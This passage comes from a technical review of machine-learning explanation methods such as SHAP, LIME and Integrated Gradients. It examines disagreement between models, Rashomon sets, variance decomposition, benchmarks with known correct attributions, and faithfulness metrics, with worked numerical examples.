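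The protocol did not control every random choice, because Hwang and colleagues found that setting the seed for KernelSHAP's sampling of feature subsets had no effect. This should mainly affect German Credit, whose 16 features have 65,536 subsets, of which KernelSHAP used at most 1,024. On the other three datasets it used every subset. Runs that used all 790 training rows as the background give an estimate of the effect's size, since they left no rows to sample. In those runs, the top three features on German Credit still differed in about 9 to 13 per cent of pairs for the two neural networks.

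### Models that agree on the label

Hwang and colleagues compared models of the same type. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares different types on 24 tabular datasets. It uses three implementations of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and a logistic regression, each trained on every dataset under three seeds, for a total of 360 models. It includes only test instances for which all five models predicted the same label, and correlates the models' SHAP rankings in pairs. Each instance gives ten pairs, so the 93,510 comparisons come from 9,351 sets of five explanations and are far from independent.

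The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of comparisons and below 0.3 in 18 per cent. It averaged 0.71 to 0.73 between implementations of boosted trees, about 0.6 between boosted trees and the random forest, and 0.40 to 0.43 between logistic regression and any of the tree models. On a census dataset, the explanations of income predictions ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest for XGBoost, and education, sex and age highest for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have noticed it only in the explanation of the logistic regression.

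The paper concludes that models with the same predictions can have different explanations, and that the type of model is the cause. The first part is true, but a difference in explanations does not mean that an explainer has failed. Suppose one lender's model scores applicants by income alone and another's by savings alone, and both approve any score above zero. With a reference of zero, an applicant whose income and savings are both 1 gets attributions for (income, savings) of (1, 0) from the first model and (0, 1) from the second. Both models approve the applicant, and both explanations are correct.

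The five models in the study were not equivalent in any strong sense either. All five predicted the same label for an average of 68.3 per cent of test instances. Even where the labels matched, one model's score could have been 0.51 and another's 0.99, and SHAP explains the scores. The paper's theoretical argument relies on such differences. A logistic regression cannot represent interactions between features and a tree ensemble can, so the two learn different functions and have different Shapley values.

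The second part of the conclusion is harder to assess because the explainer changed along with the model: TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. KernelSHAP's sampling noise was small, with a variance of 0.007 compared with 0.145 between models. But TreeSHAP can use a different value function from KernelSHAP, and the two may also have explained different outputs, such as log-odds and probabilities. The paper does not specify the value function or the output.

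A smaller test on five datasets used LIME for every model. The average correlation was 0.658 between two tree models and 0.580 between a tree model and a linear one, a gap of 0.078. With SHAP, the gap over all 24 datasets was 0.261. The paper attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, which make different models look more alike. The gap could also have shrunk because LIME was used for every model, which removed any difference caused by the SHAP algorithms. Running KernelSHAP on all five models with the same background data and model output would show which reason is right.

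A control experiment was meant to rule out randomness in training as the reason that explanations differ between models. On each of 20 datasets, the author trained XGBoost twice with different seeds and logistic regression once, all on the same split. The explanations from the two XGBoost models had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000 on every dataset, while the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. The paper infers that randomness in training explains none of the disagreement between the two model types.

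However, XGBoost's default settings use every row and every feature for every tree, so changing the seed has almost no effect. If the control used those defaults, as the main experiment did, the two models were probably identical, so their explanations would match too. A better control would retrain XGBoost on resampled training data.

Where the seed does affect training, it changes the explanations a great deal. In a further experiment, explanations from pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, and 34.4 per cent of comparisons were below 0.5. Between neural networks and tree models, the average correlation was 0.509, and 48.8 per cent of comparisons were below 0.5. Much of the disagreement between a neural network and a tree model would therefore also appear between two neural networks. The paper acknowledges that this result does not fit its account well.

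The paper also proposes a reliability score for single predictions, which is the average rank correlation over all pairs of models that agree on the label. When four models scored above 0.7 on an instance, the fifth agreed with them 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.1 per cent when they scored below 0.5. The cut-offs come from the same data as these percentages, so they may work less well on other data. For a lender, a low score means that another reasonable model would have produced different reasons, but the explanation may still describe the lender's own model correctly.

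White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, looked for a way to predict when classifiers that agree on labels rely on different features. White trained six types of classifier on five datasets in which an item can have several labels, such as emails with several topics. On average, two classifiers differed on only 0.4 to 10.7 per cent of labels, depending on the dataset, yet they often relied on different features.

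White fitted a linear approximation to each classifier's predictions and measured how far its largest weight exceeded the average weight. Classifiers tended to rely on the same features when one feature dominated. For one email label, logistic regression, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier all relied most on the same word. For another, logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour classifier shared none of their top 20 words. This relationship had the expected direction on all five datasets but was statistically significant on only two, with correlations of about −0.55. White took feature importance from each classifier's internals, using coefficients for one and a different measure for another, so some of the disagreement may again come from the measures.

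### Rashomon sets

Researchers call the models that perform about equally well on a task a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $L(M)$ is the error of model $M$ and $M^*$ is the best model, the set is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{M : L(M) \le L(M^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ determines which models are included. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, the four tree models had average accuracies of 81.8 to 82.7 per cent, and logistic regression had 79.2 per cent. Judged by these averages, a tolerance of one percentage point would include the tree models but exclude logistic regression, and with it the largest disagreements in the study. A tolerance of four points would include all five models.

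Such sets are often large when features carry similar information. If income before and after tax are almost interchangeable, a model can use either one or any mixture of the two and make practically the same predictions. The data cannot determine which of these models is best, so the ranking of the two features depends on the training run.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge et al., 2021) proposes combining the feature rankings of equally good models into a partial order, which ranks the pairs of features the models agree on and leaves the others unranked. Suppose one model ranks savings first, then income, then age, and another equally good model ranks savings first, then age, then income. The partial order would put savings above the other two and leave income and age unranked relative to each other. Averaging the ranks would also put savings first, but it would show income and age as tied,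 which neither model supports.

A consensus across models is useful to a scientist who wants conclusions that do not depend on one training run. It is less useful to a rejected loan applicant, because the lender used one particular model. If that model relied on age, the applicant needs to know, even if other models would not have used it.

The members of a Rashomon set can also differ in ways that matter legally, for instance if one uses race and another does not. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, asked whether explanations can reveal such differences. They used ten test models that based decisions about real people on race or gender but had been deliberately altered so that LIME or SHAP would attribute those decisions to a harmless feature.

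Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand. Some correctly named the protected feature and others named the harmless one. They then checked which explanation scored higher on each of three quality metrics. Between them, the two metrics that measure how much the output moves when features change made mistakes in half of the tests. The third, AXE, made none. It finds real cases that resemble the instance on the features an explanation ranks highest, then checks whether the model's predictions for those cases match its prediction for the instance.

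The experiment tested quality metrics, since no explainer produced the explanations. It covered only the case where the altered models used the same feature as the original models on real data, so a good metric had to prefer the same explanation for both. AXE depends only on the data and the model's predictions, so any explanation gets the same score for two models with identical predictions on the dataset, even if one uses income before tax and the other uses income after tax.

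### Splitting variation into shares

A variance decomposition estimates how much each factor contributes to the total variation. Suppose a study trains three models, runs an explainer on each with the same three seeds, and records how much of one applicant's score the explainer attributes to income. The attributions, in hundredths, are as follows.

| | Explainer seed 1 | Explainer seed 2 | Explainer seed 3 | Average |
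|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Model 2 | 19 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 23 |
| Average | 19 | 20 | 21 | 20 |

The usual statistical model treats each attribution as a sum,

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ the effect of trained model $i$, $b_j$ the effect of explainer seed $j$, and $e_{ij}$ whatever is specific to that combination. If these effects are independent, the total variance is $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2$.

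The predicted value for each cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. Six of the nine cells differ from their predicted values by 1, so the squared differences add up to 6. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives a leftover variance $\sigma_e^2$ of 1.5. The three model averages, 17, 20 and 23, have a variance of 9. That includes a third of the leftover variance, or 0.5, so $\sigma_a^2$ is 8.5. The seed averages have a variance of 1, and subtracting the same 0.5 gives a $\sigma_b^2$ of 0.5. Of the total variance of 10.5, the trained model accounts for 81 per cent, the explainer seed for 5 per cent and the leftover for 14 per cent.

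A study that varies one seed at a time covers only one column and one row of this table. With explainer seed 1, the three models' attributions have a variance of 4, but with seed 2 or 3 the variance is 13. Hwang and colleagues' design has this weakness, because they never combined every training seed with every explainer seed. Their overall figures pool the two sets of runs. Averaging over many applicants only partly solves the problem, since all the applicants' explanations depend on the same models and background samples.

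A fully crossed design with five seeds of each kind needs 25 explanations per instance. Hwang and colleagues report that one pass over the 9,000 test instances of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, 25 passes over 200 instances would take about 13 hours, plus training time.

Shares of variance can also show how large a reported effect is relative to other sources of variation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports that the variance of its rank correlations was 0.074 between datasets and 0.045 within them, after allowing for whether a pair of models combined a tree with a linear model. Four in ten pairs did, and this lowered the correlation by 0.261, which contributes a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.261² ≈ 0.016. By this calculation, the difference between trees and linear models accounts for about 12 per cent of the total variance and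 the dataset for about 55 per cent. The type of model clearly affects explanations, but "determines" overstates the effect.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, applied a variance decomposition to a different kind of explanation. Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break a language model's internal activity into thousands of components, also called features. One language model then describes in words what activates a feature, and another scores the description, for example by using it to predict where the feature will be active.

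The scores should reflect the features, but they also depend on how researchers run the procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts, the model that writes the descriptions, the wording of the descriptions and the design of the autoencoder. They used four kinds of score. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the shares of variance, in per cent, were as follows:

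| Score | Text collection | Draw of examples | Describing model | Wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The model that writes the descriptions accounted for 5 to 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and the random sample of example texts for up to 63 per cent. The autoencoder's design accounted for at most 2 per cent, although many papers use such scores to compare designs. A difference between two papers' scores could therefore easily come from the texts they used.

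Each row adds up to about 100 per cent without any share for genuine differences between features, although the paper's formula includes one, so the percentages are not shares of all the variation in scores. When only the describing model changed, stable differences between features made up about 75 per cent of the variance in detection scores. Including those differences in the table would reduce the describing model's share.

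Variation attributed to the draw of examples may also have other causes. Over five draws, the average simulation score of some 240 features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. If each feature's examples had varied independently, chance would have moved these averages by only about 0.02, so something common to a whole draw must have changed. For one feature, the five descriptions were nearly identical but the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that the texts used for scoring are the cause.

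A factor's share of the variation also depends on how much the tested options differ. The four text collections ranged from general web pages to computer code, while the two describing models, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, were similar in capability. Including a much weaker describing model would probably have raised the describing model's share above 5 to 11 per cent. Similarly, for attributions on tabular data, adding plain gradients, which return slopes, to a comparison of LIME and KernelSHAP would probably raise the explainer's share.

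## What happens when the right explanation is known?

To tell which explanation of a model is right, a researcher needs a case where the correct attribution follows from how the model or the data was built.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, describe three sources of right explanations. In some studies, people mark the words or image regions that matter, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. In others, researchers control the data by generating labels from a formula or planting a shortcut, and expect an accurate model to follow the same logic. The strictest studies use a white box, a model whose formula the researcher can read.

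A planted shortcut can test an explanation method only if the model has learned to use it. Suppose a researcher stamps a grey square on every training photograph of one class. If adding the square to other photographs changes the predictions, the model uses the square, and an explainer that gives it no weight has missed this. The test does not show how much attribution the square or the other pixels should get.

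Several projects provide reusable benchmarks with known correct explanations. *EXACT* (2024) is a platform with two synthetic image benchmarks and one based on magnetic resonance scans. *XAI-Units* (2025) is modeled on unit tests in software development.

### Scoring explainers on a small additive model

Let $F(x) = 2x_1 + x_2^2 + x_3x_4$, where the four features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For the instance (1, 2, 2, 1), the prediction is 8, and the known answer is the three terms 2, 4 and 2. Explainers return one number per feature, so comparing their output with the terms requires converting it first.

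SHAP measures contributions relative to the average prediction, which is 1 because $x_2^2$ averages 1. It returns (2, 3, 1, 1). Adding back the average of each term turns the 3 into 4, and the two halves of the interaction add up to 2, so the error is zero. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero returns (2, 4, 1, 1), which also matches.

LIME returns slopes. If it adds mild noise to the instance, its coefficients are close to the gradient, (2, 4, 1, 2). Multiplying them by the feature values gives (2, 8, 2, 2).

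| Explainer | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ and $x_4$ together | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | 2 | 4 | 2 | | |
| SHAP, averages added back | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, multiplied by feature values | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4.47 | 0.020 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4.47 | 0.020 |
| Plain gradient, unconverted | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.014 |

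Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It ignores their overall size, so it is small for LIME even though two of LIME's three values are double the correct size. The plain gradient does better than gradient times input only by coincidence, because $x_2^2$ and its slope $2x_2$ are both 4 at $x_2 = 2$.

LIME's intercept here is about −6, so its contributions and intercept add up to the correct prediction of 8 even though the contributions are wrong. An explanation can therefore predict the model's output well and still give incorrect attributions.

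Adding the values for $x_3$ and $x_4$ follows Carmichael and Scheirer's matching algorithm, which groups terms that share features and compares only the group totals. An explainer that gave $x_3$ a value of 10 and $x_4$ a value of −8 would also pass. If interactions link all the features, the algorithm compares only the overall total, and any method whose attributions add up to the prediction passes. Carmichael and Scheirer avoided this case in their trained models by requiring more than one group.

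### Truth about the model and truth about the data

A model may learn a different formula from the one that generated its data. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four features. The labels depend only on A and B, but C and D are correlated with them, so a model can be accurate while using only C and D. An explainer that correctly names C and D then fails a test against the formula that generated the data.

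Numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose the outcome is $2x_1$, and $x_2$ is nearly a copy of $x_1$. A model that learned $x_1 + x_2$ predicts almost perfectly. When both features equal 1, with a reference of zero, the right attribution for the model is (1, 1) and the right attribution for the data is (2, 0). If $e$ is the explainer's output, its error against the data has two parts:

$$e - t_{\text{data}} = (e - t_{\text{model}}) + (t_{\text{model}} - t_{\text{data}}).$$

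A perfect explainer returns (1, 1) and gets an error of (−1, 1), all of it due to the model. A faulty explainer that returned (2, 0) would be wrong about the model by (1, −1), but this error would cancel the model's error and give the explainer a perfect score. A study that scores explainers against the data formula therefore needs to report how far the model departs from that formula.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to close the gap between the known answer and what a model learns by designing a synthetic data generator. It produces well-separated clusters with independent features and randomly chooses which features determine the labels in each cluster. They prove that the most accurate model for such data relies on the chosen features. However, training may not produce that model, and the data lack the correlations between features that make explanation difficult in practice.

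### Three benchmarks, three right answers

The main benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 all had known answers, but they defined the right answer differently.

| Benchmark | Right answer | SHAP | LIME | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI-Bench, neural network | Conditional Shapley values of the trained model | 0.81 correlation | 0.71 correlation | SHAPR, 0.93 |
| OpenXAI, logistic regression on HELOC | The model's coefficients | 0.29 rank correlation | 0.95 rank correlation | Plain gradient and two others, 1.00 |
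| Carmichael and Scheirer, additive neural network on HELOC | The model's additive terms | 0.001 cosine distance | 0.193 cosine distance | SHAP, 0.001 |

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) introduced XAI-Bench in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. They drew features from known distributions, which let them calculate the model's expected output for any set of known features. The exact Shapley values in the table were calculated for the trained network, so differences between the model and the data do not affect this score. The features had correlations of 0.5, and the exact values were based on the conditional value function. SHAPR, a version of SHAP, estimates conditional values, while ordinary SHAP treats features as independent. SHAP therefore scores lower partly because it uses a different definition of Shapley values.

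Liu and colleagues also imitated a real dataset of wine ratings by generating artificial wines whose 11 features had the same correlations as the real ones. They labelled these wines with a nearest-neighbour model fitted to the real ratings. The methods ranked in the same order on a decision tree, with SHAPR at 0.945, SHAP at 0.825 and LIME at 0.745.

In a further test, explanation methods were scored on how well they predicted the change in expected output if one feature became unknown. On linear data with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9, but LIME's score fell by up to about 90 per cent as the correlation between features approached 0.99. But the correct answer also changes with correlation, because when the other features nearly determine the missing one, the output changes only through the small part of it that they cannot predict.

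OpenXAI's results depend even more on the definition. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 features, SHAP and gradient times input both had a rank correlation of 0.291 with the coefficients of the logistic regression. Both methods return contributions, which need not rank features in the same order as the coefficients. On a linear model, the standard formula for Integrated Gradients also multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from the reference. Its score of 1.000 suggests that OpenXAI's version leaves out that multiplication.

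Carmichael and Scheirer criticise earlier studies for this use of coefficients, and they convert each explainer's output before scoring it. On the same credit data, this conversion reverses the ranking of SHAP and LIME. SHAPR, the best method in XAI-Bench, also did worse than SHAP. For one additive model on the Boston housing data, SHAPR's error was 0.111 and SHAP's was 0.001. This is expected if the right answer is the model's own terms, because SHAPR's conditional values spread credit to correlated features.

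Across six combinations of tabular dataset and model, SHAP's cosine distance was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. The conversion favours SHAP somewhat, because it adds the average of the true contributions to SHAP's output but makes no similar adjustment for LIME's intercept. Adding the same numbers to both sets of centred values does not change the Euclidean distance between them, but it can reduce the cosine distance.

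Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 synthetic formulas and found that every explainer's errors grew with the number of features and interactions. LIME only seemed to improve with more features because it failed to explain many of the harder models, which were then left out of the average. They argue that an explainer that fails on simple additive models should not be expected to work on ordinary neural networks. However, success on additive models is only weak evidence that an explainer will work on networks with many interactions.

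### A tabular benchmark from May 2026

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) proposes a benchmark and an explainer that ranks first on it. The explainer averages the outer products of the gradients over the training data, which gives a matrix of the directions in which the model's output typically changes. It discards the weakest directions, multiplies the gradient for the instance being explained by the remaining matrix, and multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its average.

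Each of the three tasks has 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. A separate formula scores each class, and the label is the class with the highest score after some noise is added. For each feature, the right explanation is the absolute value of the winning formula's slope times the feature's distance from its average. The table shows the average rank correlation with this explanation over four seeds.

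| Task | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.707 | 0.642 | 0.696 | 0.559 | 0.521 | 0.76 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.516 | 0.511 | 0.358 | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Interaction | 0.534 | 0.466 | 0.230 | 0.432 | 0.431 | 0.62 to 0.70 |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from the design. Most features have a true attribution of exactly zero, so they are tied, while explainers of a neural network will usually give them slightly different values. If $z$ of the $d$ features have a true value of zero and tied features get their average rank, the highest possible correlation is

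$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{z^3 - z}{d^3 - d}}.$$

With 15 zeros among 20 features, the limit is 0.76. The nonlinear formulas use only two to four features each, which lowers it further. A score of 0.516 on the sparse task looks mediocre, but it is therefore close to the highest this metric allows.

The benchmark's design favours AGOP-IxG in two ways. First, it defines the right answer as a slope times a distance, which is the form AGOP-IxG uses. For a squared feature, this is twice the contribution that Integrated Gradients would return, so methods that measure contributions score lower because they measure a different quantity. Second, the benchmark scores explanations of the network against the data formula. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on noisy training labels, so it must have fitted some of the noise, possibly through irrelevant features. An explainer that reports those features may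 be faithful to the network. AGOP-IxG filters out unusual directions, which brings its explanation closer to the data but could take it further from the network.

Katakam leaves out misclassified cases because the network may have used different features there. But a correct label does not guarantee that the network used the right features. The predicted label also depends only on the differences between the three class scores, so a network could add the same function of the input to all three without changing its predictions, while the attributions for each score would change.

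LIME beats SHAP on the linear task but comes last on the other two. These results are easier to interpret, since a linear approximation suits a linear formula. On the linear task, AGOP-IxG and LIME differ by less than the variation between seeds.

### When researchers read explanations as facts about the data

Confusing the model with the data is common outside benchmarks. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers, published up to January 2026, that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. It classed 42.5 per cent of them as treating explanations of a model as evidence about the real outcome. For example, a paper might conclude that a feature makes customers more likely to leave, when SHAP only showed that it raised the model's prediction.

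Human coders and a language model, GPT-5.2, labelled the papers separately, and the researchers re-examined the cases where the labels differed. The criteria were meant to be strict, counting a paper only if it also drew practical recommendations from the explanations and never limited its claims to the model. But the rules required a severity level of 4, while the scale in the prompt stopped at 3, so the exact cut-off is unclear.

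The share was 16.1 per cent among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54 per cent among the other 125. Wang and colleagues searched the leading journals separately and stopped the broader search once they had 150 papers. The overall figure therefore depends on how they assembled the sample and is not an estimate for all business research.

They then tested whether such conclusions would be right. Almost all the papers made claims about which features matter most, and three quarters made claims about direction, so the test has a score for each. For direction, they changed one feature $j$ of an instance by an amount $\delta$ and checked whether

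$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl[e_j(x_{+\delta}) - e_j(x)\bigr] = \operatorname{sign}\bigl[G(x_{+\delta}) - G(x)\bigr],$$

where $e_j$ is the feature's attribution and $G$ is the formula behind the data. The direction score is the share of instances and changes that pass, with an allowance for changes that barely affect the true outcome. For LIME, the coefficient times $\delta$ takes the place of the left-hand difference. The strength score is the rank correlation between the overall importance of features in the trained model and in the true formula.

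The simulation had 81 datasets, one for each combination of four factors: the number of features (10, 20 or 30), the number of squared terms (0, 5 or 10), the number of interactions (0, 5 or 10) and the correlation between two features (0, 0.5 or 1). Each dataset had 5,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome. Wang and colleagues trained several types of model on each dataset, kept the most accurate one and explained its predictions for 100 test cases.

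Average scores were high, and SHAP did better than LIME. But both scores were much lower on some datasets. On the worst ones, SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5, so its ranking of features was badly wrong. LIME's direction score also fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A researcher with a single real dataset would not know whether it was one on which the method does poorly.

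In a separate experiment with models of 70 to 90 per cent accuracy, SHAP's direction score improved by about 0.10 for each five-percentage-point increase in accuracy. But accuracy alone did not guarantee a reliable explanation. In one dataset, the same feature's rank varied from 1st to 11th out of 20 across ten models with accuracies within three points of each other. Quadrupling SHAP's background data made no significant difference, so sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause.

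Wang and colleagues identify correlation between features as the most important property of the data, but their simulation tests this with only one correlated pair. At a correlation of 1, the two features are identical, so no model or explainer could recover the formula's division of credit between them except by luck. Real datasets often have many partly correlated features, so the effect may be much larger or smaller there.

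Some direction errors come from SHAP's definition and would remain even with a perfect model and exact SHAP values. Take $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$ with independent, mean-zero features. SHAP splits the interaction equally, so it gives $x_1$ a value of $x_1 + \tfrac12 x_1x_2$. At $x_2 = -1.5$, raising $x_1$ by 1 lowers the output by 0.5 but raises the SHAP value by 0.25.

### Does agreement indicate correctness?

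Researchers with real data don't know the right explanation, so Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign that an explanation is wrong. For each dataset, they took ten models from the Rashomon set, the models with nearly equal accuracy, and measured how closely their SHAP or LIME feature rankings agreed. They then correlated this agreement with the scores against the true formula.

| Explainer | What the models agree on | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with strength score |
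|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

When equally accurate models had similar explanations, those explanations usually ranked the features more correctly. Agreement on predictions was almost useless for judging the rankings, and neither kind of agreement was a good guide to the direction of a feature's effect. Researchers can therefore check feature rankings on real data without knowing the formula, by training ten models and comparing their explanations.

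The correlation is weaker evidence about explainers than it appears. The strength score compares the same explainer's output on the trained model and on the true formula, so if SHAP distorted both in the same way, the score would still be 1. The true formula also resembles another member of the Rashomon set, since it predicts the data at least as well as the trained models. If ten members have similar explanations, it is not surprising that an eleventh does too. The correlation therefore shows that agreement indicates how tightly the data constrain the model, not whether the explainer is correct.

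Agreement can also be high when every model has learned the same misleading shortcut. If all the wolves in the training data stand in snow, ten accurate classifiers may all use the snow to identify wolves, and faithful explanations of them will agree. The simulated datasets had no such shortcut.

Wang and colleagues compared one explainer across several models. Agreement between several explainers on one model is a different kind of evidence, and its value depends on whether the explainers make independent mistakes. Suppose two explainers each have a 60 per cent chance of naming the right top feature out of ten, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other nine. They agree 38 per cent of the time, and an agreed answer is right 95 per cent of the time. If a shared component makes them give the same answer, right or wrong, in half of all cases, agreement rises to 69 per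 cent, but the chance that an agreed answer is right falls to 70 per cent.

Katakam argues that judging explainers by their agreement is circular, because it rewards them for resembling each other. Many explainers share components, such as the plain gradient or a reference input.

### Averaging explanations and training for agreement

Some methods try to resolve disagreement by producing a consensus. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) converts each explainer's attributions into ranks and averages them, giving more weight to explainers that agree with the others. It measures agreement either by the overlap in top features or by neighbourhoods, that is, whether two explainers treat the same instances as similar.

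Weighting explanation methods by how much they agree can reinforce a shared mistake. Suppose a model's output is $\min(x, 1) + 0.1z$, with $x = 2$, $z = 1$ and a reference of zero. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0.1), which correctly shows that $x$ accounts for most of the output of 1.1. The plain gradient and gradient times input both give (0, 0.1), because the output stops increasing with $x$ above $x = 1$. A weighting based on shared top features gives more weight to the two methods that agree, so the consensus ranks $z$ first.

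Pirie and colleagues tested AGREE by using its consensus as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour predictor. AGREE matched or beat a simple average of ranks on seven of eight datasets when each instance had its own weights, but it was no better when each dataset had a single set of weights. The test shows whether the weights capture which features of the data help predict the outcome. They could do this even if the original neural network used quite different features.

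Averaging one explainer over several models has similar limits. Wang and colleagues tried this on their Rashomon sets but report contradictory results. They write in the main text that averaging improved SHAP's direction score, but in the appendix that it significantly lowered the score. The long tails remained in both accounts.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild et al.) introduces PEAR, which changes the model instead of combining the explanations. PEAR adds a penalty during training when two explainers disagree on how to explain the model's predictions. Agreement also improved on new data and between explainers not included in the penalty, but there was a trade-off with accuracy.

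The explainers work as before. Suppose such a penalty turned the lender's $\min(x_1, x_2)$ into the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. For the applicant with income 1 and savings 3, SHAP and Integrated Gradients would then both return (½, 1½). Both would be right about the new model, but the applicant's score would have risen from 1 to 2, and their agreement would not be evidence about the original model. If the average predicts repayment just as well, the lender has gained a model that is easier to explain; otherwise, the explainers agree but the lender makes worse decisions.

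## Can quality scores decide which explainer to trust?

For most trained models, the correct explanation is unknown, so researchers judge explanations with quality scores, which they can compute from just the model, its inputs and the explanations. A typical score measures how the model's output changes when someone alters the features that an explanation ranks highest. Other scores measure how stable an explanation is, or how few features it uses.

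### How the scores work

To compute a deletion score, a researcher replaces the top-ranked feature with a neutral value, records the model's output, then replaces the second feature, and so on down the ranking. The score is the area under the curve of these outputs. A small area is good, because the output should fall quickly once the important features are gone. Insertion starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is good.

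Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how an explanation ranks the features, and for some models every ranking gets the same scores. The loan model outputs the smaller of income and savings, so for the applicant with income 1 and savings 3, setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Deletion and insertion therefore score every explanation for this applicant the same, including one that gives savings all the credit.

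Studies of text often use comprehensiveness, which is the fall in output after removing the top-ranked features, and sufficiency, which is the fall after removing everything else. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but the two scores can favor different explanations. Suppose a model computes $0.6x_1x_2 + 0.4x_3$, all three features equal 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. One explanation ranks $x_1$ first and another ranks $x_3$ first. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.6 and removing $x_3$ lowers it by 0.4, so the first explanation has better comprehensiveness. Keeping only $x_1$ lowers the output by 1 and keeping only $x_3$ lowers it by 0.6, so the second has lower, and so better, sufficiency.

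Infidelity uses the attribution values as well as their order. It compares the change in output that an explanation $\phi$ predicts with the change that occurs when a random amount $I$ is subtracted from the input:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Lower scores are better. Attributions act as slopes in the product $\phi^\top I$, so contributions first have to be divided by the feature's distance from the reference. The next table does this for the loan applicant. In the middle column, $I$ removes income, savings or both with equal probability. In the last column, it adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature.

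| Explanation (income, savings) | Infidelity with removals | Infidelity with small noise |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (⅔, ⅔) | 0.11 | 0.0016 |
| SHAP (½, ½) | 0.17 | 0.0028 |
| Integrated Gradients (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients ranks last in one column and first in the other. Han and colleagues found a similar reversal in their life-expectancy network when they switched from zeros to noise.

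*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the word "faithful" leaves three choices open: which inputs to compare, which response counts in an explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons. The intended use has to justify these choices. In the United States, for example, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting supported some of its choices but did not settle others.

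Faithfulness correlation is less demanding than infidelity. It removes random groups of features and correlates the fall in output with each group's total attribution, so doubling every attribution does not change the score. Some studies also check whether attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference. Sarpong and Commey point out that explainers with the completeness property pass this check trivially. An explanation that divided the correct total among the features at random would also pass.

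Max-sensitivity measures stability. The researcher makes many small changes to the input, reruns the explainer each time, and records the largest change in the explanation. This assumes that similar inputs should have similar explanations, so an explainer that returned the same list for everybody would get a perfect score. The assumption is not always true. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of income and savings. For an applicant with income 1 and savings 1.05, raising income by 0.1 makes savings the smaller feature, so the gradient correctly switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and gets a bad score.

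Sparseness measures how unequal the attributions are, using the Gini index that economists apply to incomes. A related score, usually called complexity, uses entropy. Both scores are computed without querying the model, so the attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the loan applicant both get the best possible value.

### Inputs unlike the training data

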